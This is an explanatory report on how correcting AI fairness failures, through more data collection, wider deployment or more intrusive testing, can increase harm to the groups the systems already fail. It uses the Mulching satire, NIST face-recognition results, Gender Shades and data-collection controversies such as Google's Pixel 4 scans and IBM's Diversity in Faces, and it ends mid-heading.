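# When correcting an AI system's failures requires expanding the harm it causes

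## How can fixing an AI system make its harm larger?

AI systems that recognise faces, read medical scans, moderate posts or answer questions often make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Developers usually respond by collecting more examples from the group the system fails, running the system on more people in that group, or testing it on them more closely. Each of these fixes places a further demand on people the system was already failing. The demand is often worthwhile for them, as when patients who contribute scans may get a tool that stops missing their disease. But it can also leave them worse off, either because the system does damage even when it works as intended or because the improved version is used on far more people than the faulty one was.

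This report uses *harm-enlarging repair*, which is not an established term, to mean a correction of an AI system's failure that requires collecting more data from the people the system already fails, using the system on them more, or doing more testing on them. Such a repair may still be worth making. The *affected group* is the people for whom the system errs more often or does more damage.

### A Mulching Proposal

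*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satirical paper, gives the starkest example of fixing a system in a way that enlarges its harm. It describes an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns old people into food. The company's software searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, a vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones fetch them. The paper's deadpan narrators set out to make the process ethical by the standards then current in research on algorithms: fairness, accountability and transparency.

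The narrators audit the software on 900 images of the company's employees and their relatives to find what share of each racial and gender group it marks for mulching. It marks 44.6% of white cisgender (not transgender) men and 1.9% of African-American trans women. The narrators call this bias unacceptable. The engineers agree, collect photographs and social data on 3,000 more potential victims, particularly women, trans people and people of colour, and add them to the model.

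| Share marked for mulching | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| African-American trans women | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Highest of the 30 groups | 44.6% | 56.9% |
| Lowest of the 30 groups | 0.7% | 41.2% |
| Simple average of the 30 groups | 9.0% | 49.6% |

The old software would have selected 19 of every thousand African-American trans women to be killed, and the new software selects 491. Yet two measures of disparity improve. The gap between the highest and lowest groups shrinks from 43.9 percentage points to 15.7, and the ratio between them falls from about 64 to about 1.4. Both measures compare groups with one another and leave out the number of people killed. The white men, whose treatment prompted the complaint, gain nothing. Accountability and transparency also improve, because each victim now gets ten seconds to object and a list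 of the variables behind the decision, including the number of birthday cards received from relatives.

The paper's narrators promise to check whether mistakes fall evenly across groups, but their tables give only the share of each group selected, so readers can't tell whether the software got better at telling old people from young people. This hardly matters, because a mistake spares anyone the company wants the software to select. The old model's poor recognition of trans women had protected them, and the new data removed that protection. Near the end of the paper, imagined critics object that the trouble is "not how the sausage gets made, but that they're making people into sausage".

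In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for fairness that developers reach by making every group worse off, or by lowering better-served groups to the level of the worst-served. They worry mainly about systems that help people when they perform well, such as cancer detectors. A developer can equalise a detector's rates across groups by missing more cancers in one group, without finding any more in another. In the mulching case, better detection kills people instead of helping them. In both cases, a developer can achieve equality between groups while making people worse off.

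A satire can show only that such a case is possible. No real product is so one-sidedly harmful, and only evidence can show whether real repairs resemble this one. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the satire to chat models, where evidence is needed too.

### Training data, errors and thresholds

*Training data* is the collection of examples from which a system learns. A face recognition developer feeds a model pairs of photographs and adjusts its internal numbers so that two pictures of the same person score as similar and pictures of different people do not. The model tends to learn poorly what the collection lacks. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an extreme case in which a model's training set has images of only one Black person. The model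 would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would have no way to tell other Black people apart.

A *false positive* is a report of a match or condition that isn't there. A *false negative* is a failure to report one that is. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without a match or condition that the system reports as having one. Overall accuracy can conceal both kinds of error. As Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell point out, a program that never reports a certain cancer will be over 99% accurate if fewer than 1% of people have it.

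Most such systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the *threshold* above which a score counts as a match or a violation. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. In an invented example, a screening tool reads scans from 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. At a low threshold, it raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy (495 people) and misses 10 of the ill. At a higher one, it raises a false alarm for 1% of the healthy (99 people) and misses 30 of the ill. Total errors drop from 505 to 129, but if a false alarm does one unit of damage and a missed illness does fifty, total damage rises from 995 units to 1,599. A lower error count is therefore little evidence of less harm until someone has estimated how much each kind of error harms the person affected.

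Evaluators check whether a system fails one group more than another by measuring its errors separately for each group, which is called *disaggregated evaluation*. They can compare the results by absolute gap or by ratio. In an example from the Federation of American Scientists, a system errs on 2% of male faces and 4% of female faces, and a new version cuts these rates to 1% and 2%. The absolute gap has halved, but the error rate for women is still twice that for men. The ratio matters little in practice if errors are down to a few in a billion, but it can matter a great deal if the system runs on blurred images or on a very large number of people.

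### Three routes to a larger burden

The most familiar way is that the fix requires more data, and collecting it can harm the people it comes from. Websites that must keep children out can use a camera to estimate a visitor's age. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), the estimates tend to be poorest for teenagers and young adults, the people an age check is meant to tell apart. The obvious remedy is to collect more pictures of young faces labelled with their true ages. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers can recruit adults for this fairly easily, while databases of children's faces are "quite rightly" harder to come by, because capturing the images raises ethical problems. A fifteen-year-old who supplies a photograph may also be an adult before the improved system checks anyone. The difficulty is not limited to age checks. *Representation Matters*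 (2021) finds that under-representation in training data can limit a group's accuracy, but warns that naive targeted collection can burden that group with surveillance or sidestep its consent.

Fixing an AI system can also make its harm larger through wider or continued use. In 2025, Waymo robotaxis were illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo traced some of the incidents to a software fault that let a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, saying the fix was sufficient. A formal recall followed in December, covering 3,067 vehicles according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. School Transportation News'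 *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that by mid-January 2026 the school district had confirmed 24 violations, one only days old. The district again asked Waymo to keep its cars away on school-day mornings and afternoons. Children who rode the buses therefore remained exposed to the cars while Waymo found out whether its repair worked.

Waymo defended its cars in a statement printed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The company said they have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks predict, that their performance had improved since the update, and that it had worked with the district to collect data on bus lights in various conditions. If that safety record also holds around school buses, children may be better off with Waymo's cars on the road than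 with the human drivers they replace. We can't tell from the 24 violations, because that count leaves out how many buses the cars passed correctly.

The least visible way that fixing an AI system can make its harm larger is by requiring more intrusive testing. To check whether hiring software marks down gay applicants, for example, someone has to establish which applicants are gay. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes three options: ask people, have someone else label them, or infer the answer from other data. Asking gives people the most control and produces the most accurate labels, but many will decline. Labelling and inference fill the gaps, but they are less accurate and can be done without the person's knowledge. Once the information exists, others can misuse it. After users of Grindr, a dating app for gay men, learned that the company had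 shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them continued to disclose it there. Andrus and Villeneuve do not rule out collecting such data. Without it, they say, subtler discrimination is likely to stay hidden, and a group can lose the evidence it needs to make its case.

### Counting the harm

Whether any of these repairs is worthwhile depends on quantities that one can at least write down:

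**total harm = N(e·h + s) + R**

N is the number of people exposed to the system. The error rate e is the share of them it gets wrong, and h is the average harm per error, such as the damage from a false match or a missed diagnosis, so e·h is the expected *error harm* per person. The term s is the *exposure harm*, the damage from being subject to the system even when it is right. R is the *repair cost*, the burden that collecting, labelling or testing puts on people to fix the system. All the terms refer to the affected group, so they exclude the vendor's earnings and the rest of the public's gains, which would need a separate account.

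Policy work makes a distinction similar to the one between e·h and s. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the main US scientific advisory body, separates concerns about poor performance from concerns about problematic use, which can arise even when a system performs acceptably. Better technology can address poor performance, but problematic use may call for new procedures, regulation or prohibition.

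Suppose 10,000 people are exposed to an AI system with a 5% error rate. In arbitrary units, each error causes 100 units of harm, and exposure itself causes 1 unit per person. The expected harm is 5 + 1 = 6 per person, or 60,000 in total. A repair lowers the error rate to 1% but causes 10,000 units of harm itself. The expected harm per person falls to 1 + 1 = 2, so the new total is 2N + 10,000, where N is the number of people exposed. With the same 10,000 people, the total is 30,000, half of what it was. But if more than 25,000 people are exposed, the total exceeds 60,000, and the repaired system does more harm than the old one did, even with one fifth of the error rate.

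If errors were the only harm, cutting the error rate to a fifth could offset a fivefold growth in use, up to 50,000 people. The small exposure harm, which better accuracy doesn't reduce, lowers that limit to 30,000, and the harm from the repair itself lowers it further, to 25,000.

All this changes when s is negative, that is, when being processed benefits the person. Much of medicine is like this, since a correct reading of a scan can lead to treatment. Keep every other number and set s at −3:

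| | Total harm if s = 1 | Total harm if s = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired, 10,000 people | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Repaired, 10,000 people | 30,000 | −10,000 |
| Repaired, 25,000 people | 60,000 | −40,000 |
| Repaired, 40,000 people | 90,000 | −70,000 |

In the right-hand column, the unrepaired tool caused a net harm of 2 units per person. The repair turns that into a net gain of 2 units per person. Every additional patient adds to the benefit, so there is no upper limit on N, and wider use makes up for the burden the repair placed on the group. In the left-hand column, even a system with no errors would leave the group worse off than no system, because s remains. Only benefits to people outside the group could justify keeping it.

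Much of the disagreement over such repairs is about whether the system should be used at all, so people can agree on every error rate and still disagree about the repair. In the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale describes an earlier wave of researchers who wanted systems to work equally well for minorities, and a later wave who ask whether some of those systems should be used. He predicts that people who think a face recognition system is oppressive will resist adding more minority faces to it as "predatory inclusion". People who expect the system to benefit minorities will see the same addition as overdue.

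The formula makes simplifications that can change the answer. It treats s as fixed, but in the mulching case the repair raised s by making the software better at finding people, so s should be estimated again after the repair. The formula also treats R as one sum, although the same question can burden some people much more than others. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), Cooper and Abrams criticise a proposal that assigned each item of data a cost but assumed the cost was the same for everybody. Disclosing gender identity, for example, exposes trans people to discrimination that others do not face. Cooper and Abrams also object to schemes that gather extra data only on the disadvantaged group, because these shift the work of producing fair results onto that group and leave the privileged group even less surveilled, relative to the disadvantaged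 group, than before.

N needs the same care, because a system rarely reaches all groups equally. For example, *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) predicts that Black and Hispanic Americans will bear more of the effects of any improvement in police face search, because mugshot databases hold a disproportionate number of them. Harm can also grow faster than exposure. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses screening systems that raise an alert once chance coincidences pass a set number. Such a system might flag anyone with five or more. If members of one group average one coincidence each and members of another average two, the standard formula for rare random events (the Poisson distribution) gives false alert rates of about 0.4% and 5.3%. The second group has twice the exposure but about fourteen times the rate of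 false alerts, even though the software and threshold are the same for everyone. For this reason, the paper recommends that auditors measure how heavily a system screens each group, as well as how often it errs.

### Repairs that create the need for the next repair

In the worked example, the danger was that N would grow past 25,000. That happens only if someone decides to use the system more widely, and better accuracy is a natural argument for doing so. The Federation of American Scientists says that more accurate face recognition systems may be used more widely and so produce more errors in total.

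Economists call a similar pattern the rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had not reduced Britain's coal consumption, because they made coal attractive for new purposes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), which applies the idea to computing power, gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency must improve, and demand must be elastic, so that people want more of a thing as it gets cheaper. Much the same reasoning applies when a system becomes more accurate instead of more efficient. Its use grows if institutions want more of it once it errs less. An airport gate that reads passports more reliably will not cause many more people to fly, but a shop chain may well install a camera system in every branch once it raises fewer false alarms.

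A repair becomes self-reinforcing when wider use also uncovers new failures. New users bring different accents, older cameras or rarer diseases, the system does badly on them, and the developer collects more data. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a recurring cycle in which organisations deploy a system, individual reports expose egregious discrimination, and an ad hoc redesign follows. They attribute the cycle partly to missing demographic data, so on their account more testing before release could shorten it. The mulching paper includes a similar case, in which the company opens a website where the public can try the model on their own photographs, and welcomes the site as another source of data.

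The earlier numbers show how this can mislead. After the first repair, 10,000 people bear a total harm of 30,000. Suppose the operator then doubles the number of people, and the newcomers face the original 5% error rate because the training data did not cover their circumstances. The average error rate is now 3%, and the total harm, including that from the first repair, is 90,000. A second repair adds another 10,000 in harm but lowers everyone's error rate to 1%, which brings the total down to 60,000, the same as before the first repair. If the number of people doubles again in the same way, the total rises to 180,000, and a third repair lowers it to 110,000. Each repair reduced both the error rate and the total harm compared with the moment before it, but over the whole sequence the total harm nearly doubled, from 60,000 to 110,000.

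The result is different when a repair does a lot of harm but doesn't create the need for another. Suppose the 60,000 is the harm in one year, the operator keeps N at 10,000, and the repair causes 45,000 in harm instead of 10,000. The first year's total is then 65,000, which is worse than if nobody had touched the system. But the repair prevents 40,000 in harm every year, so by the fourteenth month it has prevented more than it caused. People may still object, on grounds of fairness and consent, that the wrong individuals bore the harm of the repair.

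The loop is not always bad. When s is −3, the same doublings and repairs leave the group better off after each completed repair, because everyone who joins the repaired system gains from it. Until the next repair, however, newcomers face the 5% error rate, and at that rate the tool harms them on balance.

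## Does more data from the affected group repair the failure?

More data from the affected group reduces one part of a system's error, so how much it helps depends on how large that part is. Much of this remedy's reputation comes from two audits of software that classifies faces as male or female.

### Two audits of gender classifiers

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to other developers. These classifiers sort faces into two categories and, unlike face recognition, do not identify anyone. Light-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing test collection and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point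 medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

| Share misclassified, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

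The portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

The most obvious explanation was a shortage of dark-skinned women in the training data, but none of the companies said what data it had used. Earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each tend to do better on their own populations, which fits this explanation. Buolamwini and Gebru thought skin colour might not be the whole cause, because darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were also rare in the training data.

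*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' systems on the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The largest fall, from nearly 35% to about 4%, must have been at Face++ or IBM, because Microsoft had started at 20.8%. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%; the first audit had not covered either company. This suggests that the publicity, more than general progress in the industry, moved the three companies to act. The comparison is loose, though, because there are no earlier figures for Amazon or Kairos.

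The second audit shows that companies can close most of a very large gap in months, but not that extra photographs of dark-skinned women closed it. A new version may have new training data, a new model or a new threshold, and the error rates alone can't show which change narrowed the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru had also offered their test portraits for download, so a company could have tuned its software to those images.

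### Face recognition in the latest government tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, continually tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3.

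Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. In his talk *Face Recognition* (2026), the NIST scientist Patrick Grother says that a search with a leading recent algorithm will find a person who is in the database, as long as the photographs are good enough, not too old and not manipulated. The gaps in false positives remain. Grother reports that one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, mistook two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 for the same person about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two different Ghanaian men of that age about once in 1,550. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) puts the same algorithm's rate for Nigerian women over 65 at about 1 in 72. All these comparisons used good frontal portraits, so bad photography does not explain the differences.

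Even a low false match rate can produce many false matches when software compares each face with a whole database. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will get a false match, even though the database holds fewer women.

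Algorithms differ widely on the same test. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database produced a false match. At that setting, one algorithm produced a false match in roughly 40% of searches for East Asian women, about 200 times the East European rate. Another algorithm's rates stayed within about three times the East European rate. The database held over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the software more chances to confuse them. But both algorithms searched the same database, so the larger gap is not inevitable.

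NIST attributes the gaps in false positives to developers not training the algorithms on diverse data and not training them to equalise false positive rates across groups. Only the first cause directly supports collecting more faces. Missed matches often result from poor photography. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points to under-exposed photographs of dark-skinned people and to cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people.

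### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) offers a way to work out how much of a gap more data could close. It can be explained with a hypothetical developer who trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of people.

- *Variance* is the error that arises because the resulting models disagree with one another. Each model depends on who happened to be in its sample, and a small sample makes this worse.
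- *Bias* is the error in the models' majority answer, compared with the best answer anyone could give from the same information. It usually means that the type of model is too simple to fit the group.
- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible answer would contain, because the information does not settle the question. Portraits of identical twins, for example, may not contain enough detail to tell the two apart.

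For each group, the three parts add up to the error rate:

**group error = noise + bias + variance**

In yes-or-no tasks, a model that disagrees with a wrong majority answer is right, so the variance part must be corrected to count that disagreement as a reduction in error. With this correction, the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in their noise, bias and variance.

More examples of the same kind reduce variance. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, which may place no burden on the group. Noise falls only if the developer learns something new about each person, such as the result of a further medical test. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) treats noise as a property of how people collect the data, so improving the learning process cannot remove it. Reducing noise can also expand the harm, although it does so by requiring more from each person instead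 of involving more people.

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model using the same information can give them equal expected error rates without added bias or variance. In practice, that usually means making predictions worse for the better-served group, which Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise as "levelling down". The best argument for collecting data is that it can avoid this. In high-stakes uses such as medicine, Chen and colleagues would rather spend money on samples and measurements than give up accuracy for equality. They tested their method on predictions of income, deaths in intensive care and book review ratings, and concluded that collecting data can often narrow gaps without losing accuracy.

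### How many more people a repair needs

As a group's sample grows, its error rate tends to follow a curve that is steep at first and then flattens. Chen and colleagues write it as

**error = α·n^(−β) + δ**

where n is the number of examples from the group, α sets the size of the part that shrinks, β sets how fast it shrinks, and δ is the floor made up of noise and any bias that remains. To halve the shrinking part, a developer needs 2^(1/β) times as many examples. That is four times as many if β is one half, and sixteen times as many if β is one quarter.

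In this invented example, a group's error rate is 2% + 8%·√(1000/n). As in the earlier calculations, the units are arbitrary, each error does 100 units of harm, and the system is used on 10,000 people from the group. Contributing data does 1 unit of harm to each new person.

| People from the group in the training data | Error rate | People added | Error harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | – | – |
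| 4,000 | 6% | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| 16,000 | 4% | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| 64,000 | 3% | 48,000 | 10,000 |

The first round of data collection causes the group 3,000 units of harm and prevents 40,000. The second causes 12,000 and prevents 20,000, so it is still worthwhile. The third causes 48,000 and prevents only 10,000, with almost five contributors for every person the system is used on. The third round would prevent as much harm as it causes only if the system were used on 48,000 people. No amount of collection would bring the error rate below 2%.

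A developer who has collected little data may not know how much error will remain however much more they collect. Chen and colleagues warn that this floor is often hard to estimate from a limited sample, because the error that shrinks with more data dominates the learning curve at practical sample sizes. Early success is therefore weak evidence that the next round of collection will help. A developer who collects in stages and refits the curve after each one can at least stop when it flattens.

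The simple curve also leaves out what a model learns about one group from data on other groups. *Representation Matters* accounts for this by modelling a group's error using both the number of examples from that group and the total across all groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that the best mix under this approach varied between datasets and tasks, and was not always an equal split. Where the total matters more, a developer can reduce the affected group's error by adding data from people the system already serves well.

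### Pretrained models and synthetic images

Many developers now take a model pretrained on a large dataset and *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples for their task. Alloula and colleagues tested how much the mix of groups in that smaller set matters. They used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments that might be toxic, and a simple dataset of coloured digits. For each way of dividing a dataset into two groups, they made eleven fine-tuning sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

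The results varied widely. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning set contained only older patients or none at all. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning set contained none from that source. Since that group is defined by where the images came from, the difference may be due to cameras and collection practices as much as to the patients.

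Alloula and colleagues checked three common reasons for collecting more data from a group: it was rare in the original training data, the model did badly on it, and it had an unusual proportion of positive cases. None of these reliably predicted which groups would benefit. Patients with medical support devices, for instance, made up less than 20% of the original training data, but the model did no better on them when their share of the fine-tuning set rose.

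A better predictor was how far apart the two groups are in the pretrained model's internal representation, the numbers into which it converts each image or text. If the groups overlap there, what the model learns from one carries over to the other. Alloula and colleagues prove a limited version of this for developers who retrain only the model's last layer, and report preliminary evidence that the separation is a cause and not just a correlate. Developers could measure this separation on examples they already have, before asking anyone for more.

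These experiments do not show that group data is unnecessary. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained models had been trained on a random sample of the same collections, which usually included some people from each group. The total number of people was also fixed, so adding people from one group meant removing people from the other. All the tasks were yes-or-no classifications, so the results are weak evidence of how much group data a general-purpose chat model needs. Other researchers have found that rebalancing the data helps considerably, including with pretrained models.

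Developers can use synthetic images to get more examples without asking more people for photographs. An image generator can show one face in many poses and kinds of light, which may help where those conditions cause the errors. But a generator trained on few faces from a group may produce thousands of variations on those few without adding the differences between people that its training data lacked. Grother shows that public generators already make high-quality portraits, but images can look real without helping a model tell real people apart. The developer would still need photographs of real people from the group to test whether the synthetic ones had worked.

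### Failures that more examples leave in place

Some failures begin in the camera or other sensor. Buolamwini and Gebru note that manufacturers often set default camera exposure for lighter skin, and a badly exposed photograph can lose details that no model can recover. More badly exposed photographs would lack the same details, so better lighting or a better camera would help more. The same applies to other sensors that work less well on dark skin, such as the pulse oximeters that estimate blood oxygen. Age causes a similar loss. In one of Grother's charts, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when it searched for them ten years after they were photographed in their early teens. A newer photograph would help, but getting one would require photographing the person again.

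A wrong target is harder to notice. Suppose a hospital wants software to find its sickest patients, and trains it to predict the hospital's spending on each one. If one group gets less care than it needs, its members will look healthier than they are. More records from that group will reduce the measured error in predicted spending, but the software will still pass over sick people. Bias, variance and noise do not reveal this problem, because all three measure error against the recorded answer. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in the labels from their analysis.

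Changing a classifier's threshold may not require new training data. Face++'s classifier got 34.5% of darker-skinned women wrong but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, which suggests that it was biased toward the label "male". A different threshold might have corrected many of the errors on women but caused more errors on men. Buolamwini and Gebru complained that customers could not try this because the companies had fixed the thresholds.

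Face recognition developers often recommend a threshold based on internal trials, but the people in those trials may differ from those the system will be used on. NIST advises operators to test the system themselves and set the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate. This protects that group from false matches immediately, but the system will also miss more true matches in every group, because most systems cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph. The operator still needs some photographs from the affected group for the test.

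The categories may not fit the people being sorted. The three classifiers in *Gender Shades* could answer only "male" or "female", and the companies did not say whether they meant gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned the same two labels from names, titles and appearance, and acknowledged that these labels do not address transgender identities. In 2018, Os Keyes, who co-wrote the mulching satire, made the mismatch between such categories and trans people a central objection to automatic gender recognition. More photographs of trans men and women might help a classifier guess their gender correctly more often. For someone who is neither a man nor a woman, both answers are wrong, so the error rate stays at 100% however many photographs the developer collects.

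## What did collecting the missing data cost the people in it?

People have to supply the additional data, whether or not it fixes an error. How much this harms them depends on how honest the collector is with them, whether they can later withdraw, and what the collector builds with the data.

### Gift cards for face scans

In 2019 Google was about to release the Pixel 4, a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. It wanted the feature to work on all skin tones, so it hired the staffing agency Randstad, whose contractors offered people $5 gift cards for a face scan. In October the New York Daily News published interviews with some of the workers who did the scanning, which the New York Times summarised in *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019). One former worker said Randstad had sent a team to Atlanta to look for Black homeless people, partly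 because they were unlikely to talk to the media. Another said that workers in California had orders to find homeless people and students, who would probably want the $5.

The workers also described deception. According to Vice, supervisors told them to present the scan as a "selfie game" and, if anyone asked whether the phone was taking a video, to say that it wasn't really. Biometric Update's *Google contractor accused of misleading subjects in biometric data collection project* quotes a worker who had spent a day of training learning to distract people from what was happening. People signed a consent form, but the workers said they had rushed people through it.

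Google said that its rules required truthfulness and consent, and it suspended the research. Atlanta's city attorney wrote to the company asking for an explanation. Google was partly responsible by the workers' account, which said that no Google manager was present when Randstad gave the order to focus on homeless people, but that Google was present for the instruction to seek out "darker skin tones". An honest attempt to fix the feature would have needed a similar instruction. The evidence for the rest of the workers' account comes mostly from unnamed workers. The Daily News later obtained a photograph, mentioned in *City worker saw homeless people lined up to get $5 gift card*, of homeless people queueing in an Atlanta park to be scanned. The photograph supports the claim about who was scanned, but it can't show what they were told.

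Google's purpose was fairly benign. Face unlock compares a face with the one the owner has stored, and owners can use a code instead. Dark-skinned owners would benefit from a version that worked for them. But few of the people in that queue were likely to become owners, since the phone cost $799 and they were given $5 gift cards. Google said it would delete the scans, according to one account after 18 months if the person asked, but someone who thought they had played a game would not have known to ask.

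### A million photographs from Flickr

In 2019 IBM offered researchers Diversity in Faces, a dataset of face measurements from about a million photographs, meant to reduce bias in face recognition. The photographs came from a collection that Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, had released in 2014. Law Street Media puts that collection at 99 million users' photographs. IBM did not ask the people pictured for consent. Many of the photographers had chosen licences that allow reuse, but a photographer can't consent on behalf of the person in the photograph. IBM promised to remove pictures on request, but NBC News reported in 2019 that removal was almost impossible, because the photographer had to send IBM a link to each picture and IBM had not published a list of the ones it used.

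Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to notify people and get their consent before collecting scans of their faces. *Class Action Accuses IBM of 'Flagrant Violations' of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* describes a lawsuit that Illinois residents filed against IBM in January 2020. They also sued Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the face recognition company FaceFirst for obtaining the dataset.

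None of these cases produced a ruling against a company. A judge dismissed only part of the claim against IBM, but that case and the one against FaceFirst later ended by agreement between the parties. Microsoft and Amazon won in October 2022. Both had downloaded the dataset to see whether it would make their products work for a wider range of people, but decided not to use it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022). Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the court found too little of the companies' conduct had taken place in Illinois and that they had not profited from data they never used.

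Google's case took longer. In March 2024 a judge held that the Illinois law did not cover the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Privacy Class Action Over Use of IBM Photo Database* (2024). The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, and Google got only part of it dismissed, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. Google settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms.

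After almost six years of litigation, no judge in these cases had decided whether a company may scan people's faces without consent to make software fairer. Microsoft and Amazon avoided liability partly because the data had contributed nothing to their products. At those two companies, IBM's collection had burdened the people in the photographs without helping anyone the software misidentified.

### What Zimbabwe gave CloudWalk

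There is little evidence that Zimbabwe gave its citizens' faces to the Chinese company CloudWalk, though many accounts of face recognition in Africa state that it did. On 26 March 2018 Zimbabwean officials went to Guangzhou to sign an agreement with CloudWalk covering finance, security and aviation, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Academy of Science CloudWalk to Export AI Technology to Zimbabwe*. Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* described the police and security services as the likely main users. CloudWalk would gain access to millions of African faces, which its software needed. Yao Zhiqiang, a research director at CloudWalk, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that technology tailored to Asian faces differed considerably from technology for Black faces.

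In May 2018 CloudWalk was still training its software on data it had collected itself while it waited for a database from the Zimbabwean government, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*, which draws on the Global Times interview. By January 2019 the deal had stalled. In *China's Digital Silk Road Is Looking More Like an Iron Curtain* (Prasso, 2019), a consultant who had helped broker it said the government had asked for a discount after learning that the facial data would go to China. "We were just giving away our data," he said.

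Later writers often treat the transfer as complete. Travers's *Algorithmic Coloniality?* (2024) states that the media had confirmed it, but acknowledges doubt about what had become of the agreement. Zheng's *Capturing the Face* (2026) traces the claim to a Global Times interview with Yao that has since disappeared from the newspaper's site. Biometric Update seems to have relied on the same interview when it reported that the database had not yet arrived. There is slightly better evidence that Zimbabwe received cameras, since a spokesman for its ruling party said that CloudWalk had supplied some. Zimbabwe probably received cameras and probably agreed to provide faces, but no public evidence establishes that it sent them. CloudWalk has said little about it since.

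If the faces did go to China, most of the harm to Zimbabweans would come from the software's intended use. Travers's informants, Zimbabwean professionals such as lawyers and researchers, said the cameras' targets were opposition politicians, civil society leaders and people who discuss politics online. Better recognition of Zimbabwean faces would increase the harm from exposure for all these people.

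A consent form would have done little to protect the people whose data was collected. Baker's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* reports on interviews and six focus groups held in 2019 about the country's identity schemes. Farmworkers said they did not trust the government with their data but handed it over because they needed food aid. The groups were small and unrepresentative, but people who depend on the state for food can't freely refuse to let it photograph them.

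Zheng compares CloudWalk with Transsion, another company from southern China, which sold over 30% of Africa's smartphones by 2018. Transsion tuned its cameras and face unlock for dark skin, which became one of its phones' main selling points. It is unclear how the company got the images. An employee said it had photographed its own mixed-race staff, on the view that internal pictures raised no consent issues, although it can be hard to refuse an employer. More recent research with the University of Leeds measured skin with more attention to consent. Transsion's customers chose its phones and got pictures that showed them properly, though some reviewers found that the beauty filter lightened their skin.

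### Videos of gender transition

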